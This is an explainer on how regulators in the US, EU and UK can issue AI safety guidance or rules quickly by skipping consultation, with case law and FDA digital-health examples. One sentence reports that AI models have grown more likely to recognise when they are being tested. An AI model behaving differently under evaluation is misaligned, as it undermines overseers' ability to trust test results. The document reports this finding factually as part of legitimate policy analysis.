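# Fast-track procedures for AI safety guidance and expert advisory review

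## How AI safety guidance is normally made and what a fast track leaves out

A fast-track procedure lets a regulator lawfully issue guidance, a rule or an order before completing the public consultation, expert review or waiting period that would normally come first. Governments have long had such procedures for emergencies such as disease outbreaks and unsafe aircraft. Their use for artificial intelligence is newer. The argument for it is that the most capable AI systems change within months, while an ordinary rule can take more than a year to reach the companies that have to follow it.

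AI safety guidance, in the broad sense, means documents in which public authorities set out what developers and users of AI systems should do to prevent harm. These documents may explain which models need testing for dangerous capabilities, how to protect a model from theft, or when a company has to report an accident. The consequences for a company that ignores a document depend on the document's legal form.

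### Advisory guidance and binding measures

Advisory guidance is a regulator's published view of how to comply with the law, and it creates no legal duties of its own. A binding measure is a rule or order that companies must obey and authorities can enforce with penalties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are advisory. They concern the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. All these providers must publish a summary of their training data, and providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate their models and report serious incidents. The Act defines the category by a model's "significant generality" but gives companies no way to measure it, so the Commission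 supplied a rule of thumb. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test is only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even if its training took ten times as much computation.

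No provider has to accept this reading, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission alone enforces these duties, and it said in the guidelines that it would base its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers, including fines, apply from 2 August 2026, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider that prefers another reading must be ready to defend it under threat of a fine, and many will find it cheaper to comply. The Commission also puts milder pressure on providers that have not signed its voluntary Code of Practice, by expecting them to report how they intend to comply with the Act instead.

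The US Treasury's rule on outbound investment, which took effect on 2 January 2025, is an example of a binding measure. The Treasury made it on national-security grounds, so it is a safety rule only in a broad sense, but like the Commission's guidance it uses the amount of computation used in training as a threshold. US investors must notify the Treasury of certain investments in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, and they may not make those investments if training used more than 10²⁵. An investor who fails to notify the Treasury or makes a prohibited investment has broken the rule and faces penalties for that alone. The Commission, by contrast, would have to show that a provider had breached the AI Act itself, and the 10²³ figure would be only part of its argument.

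The form of a measure also determines how easily a regulator can change it. The European Commission can rewrite its own guidelines. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the Commission can add uses to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems by delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under powers in the Act. Only new legislation can change the list of prohibited practices.

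### The ordinary route and how long it takes

A regulator drafts a text and publishes it with its reasons. Companies, researchers and anyone else interested can comment until a fixed date, and the regulator takes expert advice at the same time or soon after. It then revises the draft and adopts it. For a binding US rule, the agency must also answer significant objections in writing, and the rule normally can't take effect until at least thirty days after it is published. Opponents can go to court, where judges may set aside a US rule if its reasoning is arbitrary or the agency skipped a required step. Advisory guidance has fewer of these safeguards, since US law lets agencies issue it without inviting comments.

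The dates of the two examples show what the route costs in time.

| Stage | US Treasury investment rule | EU guidelines on general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | 14 August 2023 (outline); 5 July 2024 (full draft) | 22 April 2025 |
| Comments close | 28 September 2023; 4 August 2024 | 22 May 2025 |
| Draft goes to member states | does not apply | 30 June 2025 |
| Final text | 28 October 2024 | 18 July 2025 |
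| Effect | 2 January 2025 | 2 August 2025, when the duties they explain began to apply |
| First notice to effect | 507 days | 102 days |

The Treasury accepted comments for 75 of its 507 days, and the Commission for 30 of its 102. They spent most of the remaining time reading the replies, redrafting the text and clearing it inside government. A regulator that drops the comment period therefore saves a month or two directly, and more time by not having to deal with the replies.

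Legislation is slower than guidelines, even when legislators are in a hurry. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's article that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Ordinary work on guidelines can also run late. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and it was still preparing them in May 2026.

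### The four steps that urgency can remove or postpone

A fast track can skip notice, comment, expert review or the delay before guidance takes effect, or postpone one or more of them until after the decision. Each of these steps guards against a different kind of mistake. The law sets a test for skipping or postponing them, which is called "good cause" in the United States and takes other forms elsewhere.

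Notice lets people discover that a measure will affect them. The largest AI developers have regular contact with regulators and will usually hear of a plan anyway. A small company that adapts another firm's model for its own product probably will not, even though the Commission's guidelines also determine when such a company becomes a provider with its own duties. Without notice, a measure is more likely to cover people nobody had in mind, or to miss people who should clearly be covered given its purpose.

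The comment period brings in facts that the regulator lacks, and one figure in the EU guidelines changed after consultation. The European Commission's consultation draft set a compute threshold below the final 10²³, supported by reference examples that included several smaller models. The Commission later concluded that academic groups and research non-profits had trained those models purely for research, and so the models did not represent what the Act should cover. It then raised the threshold. The Commission does not credit any respondent with the correction, so the comments may not have caused it. Still, without a consultation stage, it would have issued the lower threshold. The law firm Orrick compared the two texts in *EU Commission* (2025) and noted that the Commission's position had evolved on a number of points.

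Expert review tests the technical premise of a measure, which commenters with a commercial stake may have no reason to question. It should catch a well-drafted rule that measures the wrong thing. Training compute thresholds are a current example. Developers can now improve a model after training by letting it use more computation when it answers, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments called for at the 2023 AI Safety Summit and more than 100 experts helped prepare. A threshold that counts only training compute may therefore miss a capable model. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that training compute is an imperfect proxy, but keeps the measure because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

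The delay before a measure takes effect gives companies time to comply and opponents time to reach a court before the measure does damage. Without it, companies may be in breach on the first day simply because they are not ready, or may produce paperwork instead of taking real precautions. The EU guidelines came out only fifteen days before the duties applied, though this was less harsh than it looks because the Act setting out those duties had been published a year earlier and fines were still a year away. Regulators also need time to prepare. When the European Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus to postpone the Act's high-risk rules, it cited late technical standards and member states that had not yet designated enforcement authorities.

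### Where the expertise comes from

"Expert advice" can refer to quite different people, and a regulator may have consulted one group while lacking another.

Independent scientific panels consist of specialists who serve as individuals. The EU has a 60-member Scientific Panel under the AI Act. Independence makes the experts' judgement credible, but they often have less information than the companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that developers withhold much of the relevant information, including details of training data and internal test results, and that leading companies run more capable systems in-house than any the public can use. A panel that relies on published research also lags behind current developments. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report appeared in February and drew on evidence published before December 2025.

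Members of a stakeholder committee represent particular groups. The AI Act provides for one such committee, an advisory forum with seats for industry, small companies, civil society and academia. A committee like this is well placed to judge whether a proposed duty is workable and what it would cost, but it is less able to judge how dangerous a model is, because the members who know most about the model may work for its developer.

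Evaluators inside government test models themselves. The main examples are the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI models. They suit urgent decisions because they are already on staff, and developers may give them access to models before release. But they answer to the government whose measure they are assessing, and outsiders may be unable to check work that relies on confidential access.

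In practice the categories overlap. For the 2025 guidelines, the Commission used a pool of experts that its own science service, the Joint Research Centre, had set up to advise on how to classify models. The AI Board, which saw the draft on 30 June, is a committee of member states that provides political and administrative scrutiny more than scientific advice.

A large consultation does not guarantee much expert review. Before proposing the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission received 718 responses in its first round of consultations and 513 in a later call for evidence on its wider digital package, and 106 small businesses answered a separate questionnaire. The Commission acknowledged that beyond these consultations it had relied mainly on its own internal analysis. It also carried out no new impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. It did not need to declare urgency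 to do any of this. A fair comparison therefore measures fast tracks against the ordinary procedure as regulators actually follow it, which can be less thorough than the textbook sequence.

### The case for speed and the evidence dilemma

The simplest argument for a fast track is that the subject of the rule changes while the regulator consults. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) into one capabilities index. The lead on that index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader led for about seven weeks. GPT-4, the leader before this period, had led for 352 days.

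OpenAI's o3-pro took the lead on 10 June 2025, after the public consultation on the EU guidelines had closed and before the member states saw the draft. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August, five days after the duties began to apply. The lead also changed twice between the full draft of the Treasury's rule in July 2024 and the rule's entry into effect, passing to o1-mini and then to o1. Both models owe part of their strength to computation done while answering, which a threshold for training compute does not count.

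Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the gap is within the margin of error, and it expects that several of the leads would be moderately longer under a stricter test. A new leading model also does not necessarily bring a new danger. The seven-week figure therefore indicates how quickly a regulator's knowledge of the best available model becomes outdated, but it does not show that the regulator's rules need replacing that often.

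Regulators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. Their report recommends no policy, and the dilemma gives reasons both for acting early and for waiting.

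Supporters of a fast track can point to irreversible decisions. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), no authority can recall them, and a safety rule issued a month later will not reach the copies already in circulation. The harm from waiting may be permanent in such cases, whereas a regulator can in principle withdraw a mistaken rule.

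One argument for delay is that early guidance can become entrenched. Companies build their testing and documentation around the first text they receive, and a regulator that has publicly announced a threshold has some reason to keep it. Early evidence is also unusually poor in this field. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and they report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. An emergency measure based on a single test result, whether alarming or reassuring, may therefore have little evidence to support it.

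How much a normal consultation would help depends on what the regulator does not know. If a company has the missing information, the regulator may learn some of it during a thirty-day comment period, provided the company wants to share it. If no one yet knows how to measure the risk, another month of comments will not settle the matter, and the regulator will face much the same uncertainty under either procedure.

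## Who may declare urgency and on what grounds

A regulator needs a legal ground to act before consulting anyone. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the regulator normally decides for itself whether it has one. The three systems differ in what the regulator must show and in who can overturn its finding.

### The wording of the tests

The main US test is in the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules. An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds for good cause that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Act also requires the agency to publish this finding with the rule and briefly explain its reasons (text from OpenJurist).

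Courts rarely distinguish between "impracticable" and "contrary to the public interest", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), a survey of the case law. Agencies often cite both when waiting would put people in danger. For example, a court let the Federal Aviation Administration skip notice and comment for helicopter safety rules after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Courts have also accepted good cause where the procedure itself would do harm, as when advance notice of a price freeze would cause a rush to raise prices. "Unnecessary" is a separate, narrower ground that generally covers only rules so minor or automatic that the public would have little to say about them.

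Agencies use the good-cause exception often. From 2003 to 2010, they issued about 35% of major rules (broadly, those with a yearly economic effect of at least $100 million) without proposing them first, and cited good cause for about 77% of these, or roughly one major rule in four. Good cause also allows an agency to waive the thirty-day delay before a rule takes effect, and some courts require less justification for this waiver. Export-control law has its own exemption from the ordinary procedure.

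The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, must meet a stricter test. It can issue an "emergency temporary standard" that binds employers as soon as it is published. The Secretary of Labor must first show that employees face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or agent or from a new hazard, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The Supreme Court (2022) noted that the Secretary had used this power only nine times before COVID-19.

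The test at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is much looser, and it applies to advisory guidance. The FDA normally publishes its more important guidance as a draft and takes comments before using it. Under the FDA (2019) regulation, it can skip that step if it determines that prior public participation is "not feasible or appropriate", wording that was still in place as of August 2026. The phrase does not require an emergency, and "appropriate" is broad. The FDA described this power, along with faster outside review, as critical to its work during the pandemic, and relied on the test again in 2026.

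In the EU, the European Commission can use an urgent procedure on "duly justified imperative grounds of urgency". This test comes from Regulation 182/2011, which governs how member states supervise the Commission's implementing acts, the binding measures it adopts to apply an EU law uniformly. Under the urgent procedure, the Commission can adopt such an act immediately and put it to a committee of member states afterwards. The regulation does not define the grounds, but the Commission can use the procedure only where the underlying law provides for it. The EU's data protection law does so for cases where a foreign country no longer protects Europeans' personal data adequately. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, refers only to the ordinary committee procedure.

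The United Kingdom has no single test for urgency. Ministers make much of the country's detailed law as statutory instruments, some of which Parliament must first approve in draft. Certain Acts let a minister make the instrument before that vote, and each Act sets its own condition. The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which ministers used for the COVID-19 lockdowns in England, has typical wording. The instrument must declare that the minister believes it is necessary "by reason of urgency" to make it without prior approval. The legal condition is therefore the minister's opinion, and nobody has to prove an emergency before the instrument takes effect.

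| Test | Who decides | What must be shown | Are reasons published? | Must an expert agree? | Who can contest the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US good cause | The agency making the rule | Notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest | Yes, briefly, with the rule | No | Anyone the rule harms, in federal court |
| OSHA emergency standard | The Secretary of Labor | Grave danger to employees, and a standard necessary to protect them | Yes, with the standard | No | Anyone the standard harms, in a federal appeals court |
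| FDA guidance | The FDA | Prior participation is not feasible or appropriate | The test itself does not require it | No | Anyone, by comment or complaint to the FDA; lawsuits are difficult because guidance does not bind |
| EU urgent implementing act | The European Commission, where the underlying law allows it | Duly justified imperative grounds of urgency | Yes, in the act | No; member states give an opinion afterwards | Member states, EU institutions and companies the act directly affects, in the EU courts |
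| UK instrument made before a vote (1984 Act) | The minister | The minister's opinion that urgency makes it necessary | The declaration, but not necessarily the reasons | No | Parliament, by refusing approval; people affected, by judicial review |

None of the five tests requires an expert to agree that the matter is urgent. A regulator may still want expert evidence, because a court may later ask what the claim of urgency was based on.

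### How US courts examine the claim

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules, covered all three grounds for good cause in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered makers of heavy diesel engines to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 95%, starting in 2010. Most spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a technology that met the standard. Navistar chose another technology that did not, and stayed in the market by using emission credits it had saved. In October 2011 it told EPA that the credits would run out in 2012.

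EPA responded on 31 January 2012 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The rule let manufacturers sell engines that broke the standard if they paid a penalty of $1,919 per engine. Navistar's competitors sued, and the court struck down the rule.

EPA said that a comment period was impracticable because Navistar might be unable to sell its full range of engines. The judges found harm only to one company that had made a poor choice, and no threat to the environment, safety or national security. EPA also called comments unnecessary because the rule was temporary and only put numbers into an existing formula. The court answered that a short lifespan does not excuse skipping comment, and that Navistar's competitors plainly cared whether the penalty should be available at all. Finally, EPA said that acting without comment posed no risk to the public interest. The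 judges held that this reversed the test, because an agency has to show that *holding* a comment period would harm the public.

Three months later, after taking comments, EPA issued a final rule with higher penalties, as the D.C. Circuit (2013) recounted in a later case. The comments may have led to the increase, but the judges in *Mack Trucks* had already expressed strong doubts that the original penalty protected the companies that had complied.

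Two years later, in *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the same court (the D.C. Circuit) looked more closely at evidence. The case concerned a public fund that pays for captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. Costs had risen sharply, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) suspected that one company's practice of giving phones away was encouraging misuse. In January 2013 the FCC imposed interim restrictions without notice, saying the fund could run short.

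The FCC made no factual findings to support this fear. According to a commissioner who partly dissented, the fund had $128 million for the year and had paid out $70 million in the first six months. He estimated that it would owe between $108 million and $159 million for the rest of the year. The court accepted that this might be cause for concern but called it "hardly a crisis". The FCC had not shown when the money would run out, or that this would happen before a comment period could end. It also had not shown that it lacked alternatives such as borrowing or temporarily raising contributions. The judges left open whether a better-documented financial emergency could qualify.

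Courts also decided how much to defer to agencies. The D.C. Circuit said it would defer to an agency's reasonable factual findings and expert judgements, but would decide for itself whether these amounted to good cause. Some other courts were more deferential. The Congressional Research Service expects a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, to bring them closer to the D.C. Circuit's approach. An agency could therefore expect courts to defer somewhat to its technical finding that an AI model is dangerous, but not to its conclusion that the danger left no time to consult.

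The court in *Sorenson* also struck down two of the final rules that the FCC had adopted after taking comments. The FCC had little or no evidence of the fraud the rules were meant to stop, and one rule contradicted the evidence the agency did have. This part of the ruling concerned the substance of the rules, so a genuine emergency would not have made them valid.

Courts also generally reject a claim of urgency when the agency created or worsened the emergency by waiting, and several have done so after delays of six to eight months. Neither a deadline set by Congress nor a staff shortage counts as good cause on its own. In 1984, however, the D.C. Circuit accepted the two together for an agency that had to make a complex set of rules on a tight schedule with three full-time employees.

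A successful challenge may change little if the agency has since followed the normal rulemaking procedure. In *Mack Trucks*, the court refused to excuse EPA's error merely because the agency was preparing a proper rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), however, the agencies had taken comments after issuing interim rules and had then adopted final ones, and the Supreme Court treated the lack of earlier notice as harmless. The Congressional Research Service concludes that final rules made this way are now well protected against procedural challenges, and that courts may dismiss challenges to the interim rules they replace. A company that lost money under the interim rule may still have a case, as Sorenson did after the FCC refused to pay it.

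### The vaccine rulings of January 2022

On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked one emergency rule about COVID-19 vaccination and let another take effect. Both decisions were provisional, made while the main lawsuits continued. The results differed because the agencies had different underlying powers, not because the Court found only one of the emergencies real.

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), usually known as *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court blocked an emergency temporary standard that required employers with at least 100 workers to make sure that staff were either vaccinated or regularly tested and masked. The majority blocked it because Congress had given OSHA power over workplace safety, "not broad public health measures". The majority also set out the "grave danger" test for emergency standards but did not decide whether the COVID-19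 virus met it, so a legal commentary on JD Supra is wrong to say that the standard failed the emergency test.

The Supreme Court's three dissenting justices did address urgency, arguing that the virus was a new hazard and a harmful agent, and that it had killed more than 725,000 Americans by the time OSHA acted. *How Not to Read the OSH Act*, an article on the labour-law site OnLabor, criticises the majority's reading of OSHA's powers and accuses the majority of ignoring a definition in the statute. The Court decided the case on the question of OSHA's powers, so the ruling gives little guidance on how grave a danger must be to justify urgent action.

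In an interim final rule of 5 November 2021, the Secretary of Health and Human Services required many healthcare facilities to have their staff vaccinated to keep receiving money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the rule take effect by five votes to four. It held that the Secretary had the power to set this condition.

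The Court then ruled separately on urgency. The Secretary had said that further delay would endanger patients because the Delta variant was spreading and winter was approaching. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) explained, the majority found the aim of cutting infections before the winter flu season specific enough to justify skipping notice and comment. The majority also held that the agency could claim urgency even though it had spent two months preparing the rule. Justice Alito disagreed, pointing out that vaccines had been widely available for ten months before the rule appeared.

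Under the two rulings, a regulator needs both a real emergency and a power that covers it. An agency with no authority over AI developers does not gain it when a model proves dangerous.

### Good cause as a ground for repeal

In *Mack Trucks*, EPA claimed urgency to relax a standard. President Trump's memorandum *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, of 9 April 2025, made similar use of the good-cause exception a general policy. It directed agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment where the exception allows. Agencies were to give priority to rules that conflict with ten listed Supreme Court decisions and to explain briefly in each case why the exception applied.

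The White House argued that keeping and enforcing an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. The second argument has some support in the case law. The D.C. Circuit has called inviting comments a "futile gesture" when an agency has no discretion over the action. In *Friends of Animals v. Bernhardt* (2020), it also let the Interior Department withdraw, without comment, rules that the court had already found procedurally defective. Supporters can add that each month of consultation leaves companies bound by a rule that should not exist.

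The first argument is hard to reconcile with *Mack Trucks*, where the question was whether a comment period, rather than the old rule, would harm the public. The second argument is strongest when a court has already ruled on the regulation in question. Otherwise the agency has to judge how far a decision about another rule extends, and people outside the agency may have good reasons to disagree. In *Consumer Energy Council v. FERC* (1982), the D.C. Circuit said that whether a regulation is defective is itself worth putting out for comment. It has also said that an agency must consult before abandoning a whole rule because a court found part of it unlawful.

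Agencies then claimed good cause for several kinds of deregulation in 2025. Some postponed compliance deadlines for rules they were reconsidering, and the Energy Department repealed its definition of "showerhead" under a separate presidential order. The Congressional Research Service's survey, updated in late August 2025, cites older cases that bear on the memorandum's reasoning, but no ruling on a repeal made under the memorandum. If courts accept the White House's arguments, an administration could remove an AI safety rule as quickly as an earlier administration had imposed it.

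### A dangerous finding on a Friday

Suppose a US agency has authority over AI developers. On a Friday, an evaluator reports to the agency that a newly released AI model gives unskilled users serious help in attacking hospital networks. The agency wants a rule in force on Monday that requires developers to block this kind of help. The evaluator cannot declare urgency unless it has the power to make rules, even if it works for the government. That would exclude CAISI, which does not regulate developers.

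An agency would have a good argument that public comment was impracticable if an evaluator had used an AI model to reproduce an attack on realistic copies of hospital systems and criminals were already using the model. The agency should also record how soon it expected harm and why the ordinary procedure would finish too late, since the FCC's claim of urgency failed in *Sorenson* for lack of such details. The agency's argument would be much weaker if the evaluator had reported only that the model "could" help attackers, or if the developer had already agreed to disable the feature over the weekend.

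The agency's own delay can also weaken its claim of urgency. If it had received the same result in March and did nothing until October, a court would probably find that the agency had helped create the emergency. *Biden v. Missouri* offers the agency some protection if it spent two months checking the finding and drafting the rule, but that case involved a seasonal threat the Court could easily recognise.

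The public-interest ground would apply if advance notice made matters worse. For example, if a rule would make a developer take down a model's downloadable weights, announcing it might cause thousands of people to copy the model before the rule took effect. Courts accepted a similar argument for oil price controls in the 1970s because sellers can change prices quickly. They rejected it in a 1992 case about energy construction projects because the agency had no evidence that project developers could speed up their plans to escape a new rule. Downloading a model is more like changing a price, but the agency would still need evidence that people were likely to do it. The argument would be much weaker if copies had already spread widely or if the model ran only on the developer's own servers.

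The agency could not plausibly call comments unnecessary, because developers and hospitals would both have a strong interest in the rule. It would also fail to justify skipping comments if the urgency were purely commercial. If a developer missed a deadline for safety tests and asked the agency to suspend the requirement so that it could launch on Monday, its position would be close to Navistar's.

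OSHA would struggle to use its emergency power here because the power requires a danger to employees, and the most obvious danger is to patients. A model that helped attackers take control of factory machinery might create a grave danger at work, but OSHA would have to show a hazard specific to those workplaces and explain why an emergency standard was necessary. A general threat of cybercrime would face the same objection as the vaccine standard.

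The FDA could meet its test more easily, because it could reasonably find prior participation "not feasible" if makers of networked medical devices needed advice within days. A report that had gone unread for months would weaken that claim, though the FDA might still call prior comment inappropriate. The FDA would be advising device makers, and the developer of a general-purpose model would have no duty to follow that advice.

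In the EU, attacks already under way would be strong evidence of imperative grounds of urgency. The case for urgency would be weaker if member states could vote on a draft by written procedure within a few days. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, however, the Commission could not use an urgent implementing act and would have to rely on its powers over the individual provider.

A British minister would need an Act that covered AI developers and allowed instruments to be made before Parliament voted on them. If that Act used wording like the 1984 Act's, the evaluator's report would probably be enough, because the minister would only have to believe that urgency made the step necessary, and a court would normally ask whether that belief was rational. The belief would be difficult to defend if Parliament was sitting and could vote in time, or if the instrument was not due to take effect for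 several months.

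## Advisory guidance issued before public comment

On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued two final guidance documents on digital health without first publishing drafts for comment. One covers clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients, and the other covers "general wellness" products such as fitness trackers. Developers increasingly build AI into both kinds of product. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary gave a policy reason for the changes rather than an emergency, saying they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

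The FDA has detailed written rules for issuing guidance, so outsiders can compare what it did in January with what those rules required.

### The FDA's rules for issuing guidance

The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019). FDA staff must follow them whenever they first tell a broad audience about an expectation that is not obvious from the law. Staff may not announce a new policy informally in a speech or journal article, although the law firm Arnold & Porter says the FDA has at times used journal articles this way under the current administration.

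The FDA's procedure depends on how important the guidance is. Level 1 guidance gives the agency's first interpretation of a legal requirement, makes more than a minor change in interpretation or policy, or deals with complex scientific or highly controversial issues. All other guidance is Level 2, which covers existing practices and minor changes.

For Level 1 guidance, the FDA normally issues a draft, takes comments and then issues a final version, announcing both versions in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It may also choose to hold public meetings or show the draft to an advisory committee. Unlike an agency making a binding rule, it does not have to answer objections in writing.

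The FDA can skip the draft in two situations, which have different conditions.

| Type of guidance | When the FDA may use this route | Federal Register notice | When the public can comment | When the FDA starts using the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, with a draft | Always; this is the default | For the draft and again for the final text | On the draft, and at any time afterwards | After reviewing comments and issuing the final text |
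| Level 1, for immediate implementation | If it determines that prior public participation is not feasible or appropriate | When it issues the guidance | From publication | Immediately |
| Level 2 | If the guidance sets out existing practice or a minor change | Not for each document | From publication | Immediately, unless it says otherwise |

A company would see little difference between Level 2 guidance and Level 1 guidance for immediate implementation, since both apply at once and invite comments later. But the FDA needs a reason to skip prior comment only for important changes (Level 1), so an agency could avoid giving a reason by calling a change minor (Level 2).

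Although guidance does not bind companies, FDA employees may depart from it only if they have an appropriate justification and a supervisor agrees. A company whose product matches an example in the guidance can be fairly confident that the FDA will not intervene.

### What changed for decision support software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, so developers can sell it without FDA review. To qualify, the software must work from ordinary medical information, not scans or sensor signals. It must also give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently check the basis for them.

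The main change is to the FDA's 2022 policy of treating software as a device if it gave the professional a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA still holds that a specific output or directive falls outside the exemption. But it now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions, an approach lawyers call enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) pointed out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary on a food and drug law blog, that the result for developers is the same as an exemption, except that the FDA can withdraw it more easily.

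For example, a program might predict a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. In 2022, the FDA said that a risk score for a specific disease was a device output. Under the 2026 guidance, it does not intend to enforce device requirements for this program. It would still regulate a version that predicted a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have too little time to check the reasoning. It would also regulate a version that used genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

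The other changes were smaller. The FDA now asks developers to explain their algorithms at a level of detail suited to the user and to avoid overloading professionals with information. Gonzalez and Newberger thought this would help companies protect proprietary technology. The FDA also moved its objection to software for time-critical decisions from one condition of the exemption to another, which had no practical effect because software has to meet all the conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA webinar presentation (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), still listed programs that raise an alarm for stroke or sepsis as devices.

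Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) found that neither document expressly changes the FDA's approach to AI, although Makary promoted both as a help to it. Like any other program, an AI program must still let the professional understand the basis for its recommendation. The documents affect AI indirectly, by letting developers bring more products to market without FDA review, including some that will use AI.

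### A blood pressure wearable before and after

One product shows the change in the wellness guidance most clearly. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, about a feature that estimates the user's blood pressure. WHOOP called it a wellness feature, but the FDA considered the product a medical device regardless of the label, because measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

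Less than six months later, the FDA took a different view of a very similar product. Its *General Wellness* (2026) says that non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation may count as wellness products if their makers intend them only for wellness uses. *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026), another FDA webinar presentation, describes one of the new examples, a wrist-worn product that measures blood pressure with a light sensor and helps users track their activity and recovery. The FDA considers it a low-risk wellness product as long as the readings are validated and the company makes no claims that imply medical use.

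Gonzalez and Newberger concluded that the new text "guts" the warning letter. Arnold & Porter was more cautious, saying the example may indicate a more relaxed position. The FDA's example does not name WHOOP, and a company would still have to satisfy every condition.

Those conditions leave much of the checking to the manufacturer. The FDA accepts manufacturer testing as validation and does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they comply with device rules. It also states that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. A user with undiagnosed high blood pressure could therefore rely on readings from a product that only its manufacturer has tested.

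The wellness guidance also has a problem that commenters could have pointed out in a draft. Gonzalez and Newberger noted that the FDA allows products to show clinical values if they are validated, but elsewhere prohibits diagnostic thresholds. A product may tell users that seeing a health professional could help, but not that their reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse consumers.

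The FDA's decision support guidance does not say how far ahead a program must predict to avoid being time-critical. Its examples allow a prediction of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant and exclude one for a heart attack within 24 hours, so developers have to guess about the period in between.

### Why the FDA did not ask for comments first

In the preface to the wellness guidance, the FDA invites comments but does not explain why it had not asked for them earlier. Arnold & Porter raised the possibility that the FDA had classed both documents as Level 2, in which case it needed no reason. But the firm thought the size of the changes and Makary's statements pointed to Level 1. The FDA would then have had to determine that prior participation was not feasible or appropriate, and the firm saw no indication that it had.

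The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger called the lack of public comment "unusual" for changes that were more than minor. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) noted that the FDA had skipped a comment period typically required for such announcements. The law firm suggested that the timing was linked to TEMPO, a recently announced pilot programme in which the FDA will relax enforcement for selected digital health devices while it gathers data on their use. Companies deciding whether to join needed to know which products the FDA regarded as devices.

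That is a good reason to issue guidance soon, but a weak reason to say that consultation was not feasible. The FDA gave the public 90 days to comment on an earlier draft of the decision support guidance, and it could have set a shorter period in January. It could more easily have argued that consultation was not appropriate, either because it already knew the industry's views from years of complaints or because uncertainty was keeping useful products off the market. It would then have had to defend that claim in public.

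The drug industry association PhRMA had warned against wider use of the exception when the FDA reviewed its guidance practices after the pandemic. It said that exceptions made in extraordinary circumstances should not become the agency's general practice, according to *Industry advises FDA not to issue more guidances*, a report from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. PhRMA accepted that some Level 1 guidance could go ahead without prior comment. Its members had little direct interest in fitness trackers, but drug companies have the same reason as software companies to want notice of a policy that might hurt them.

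### The dispute over the 2022 guidance

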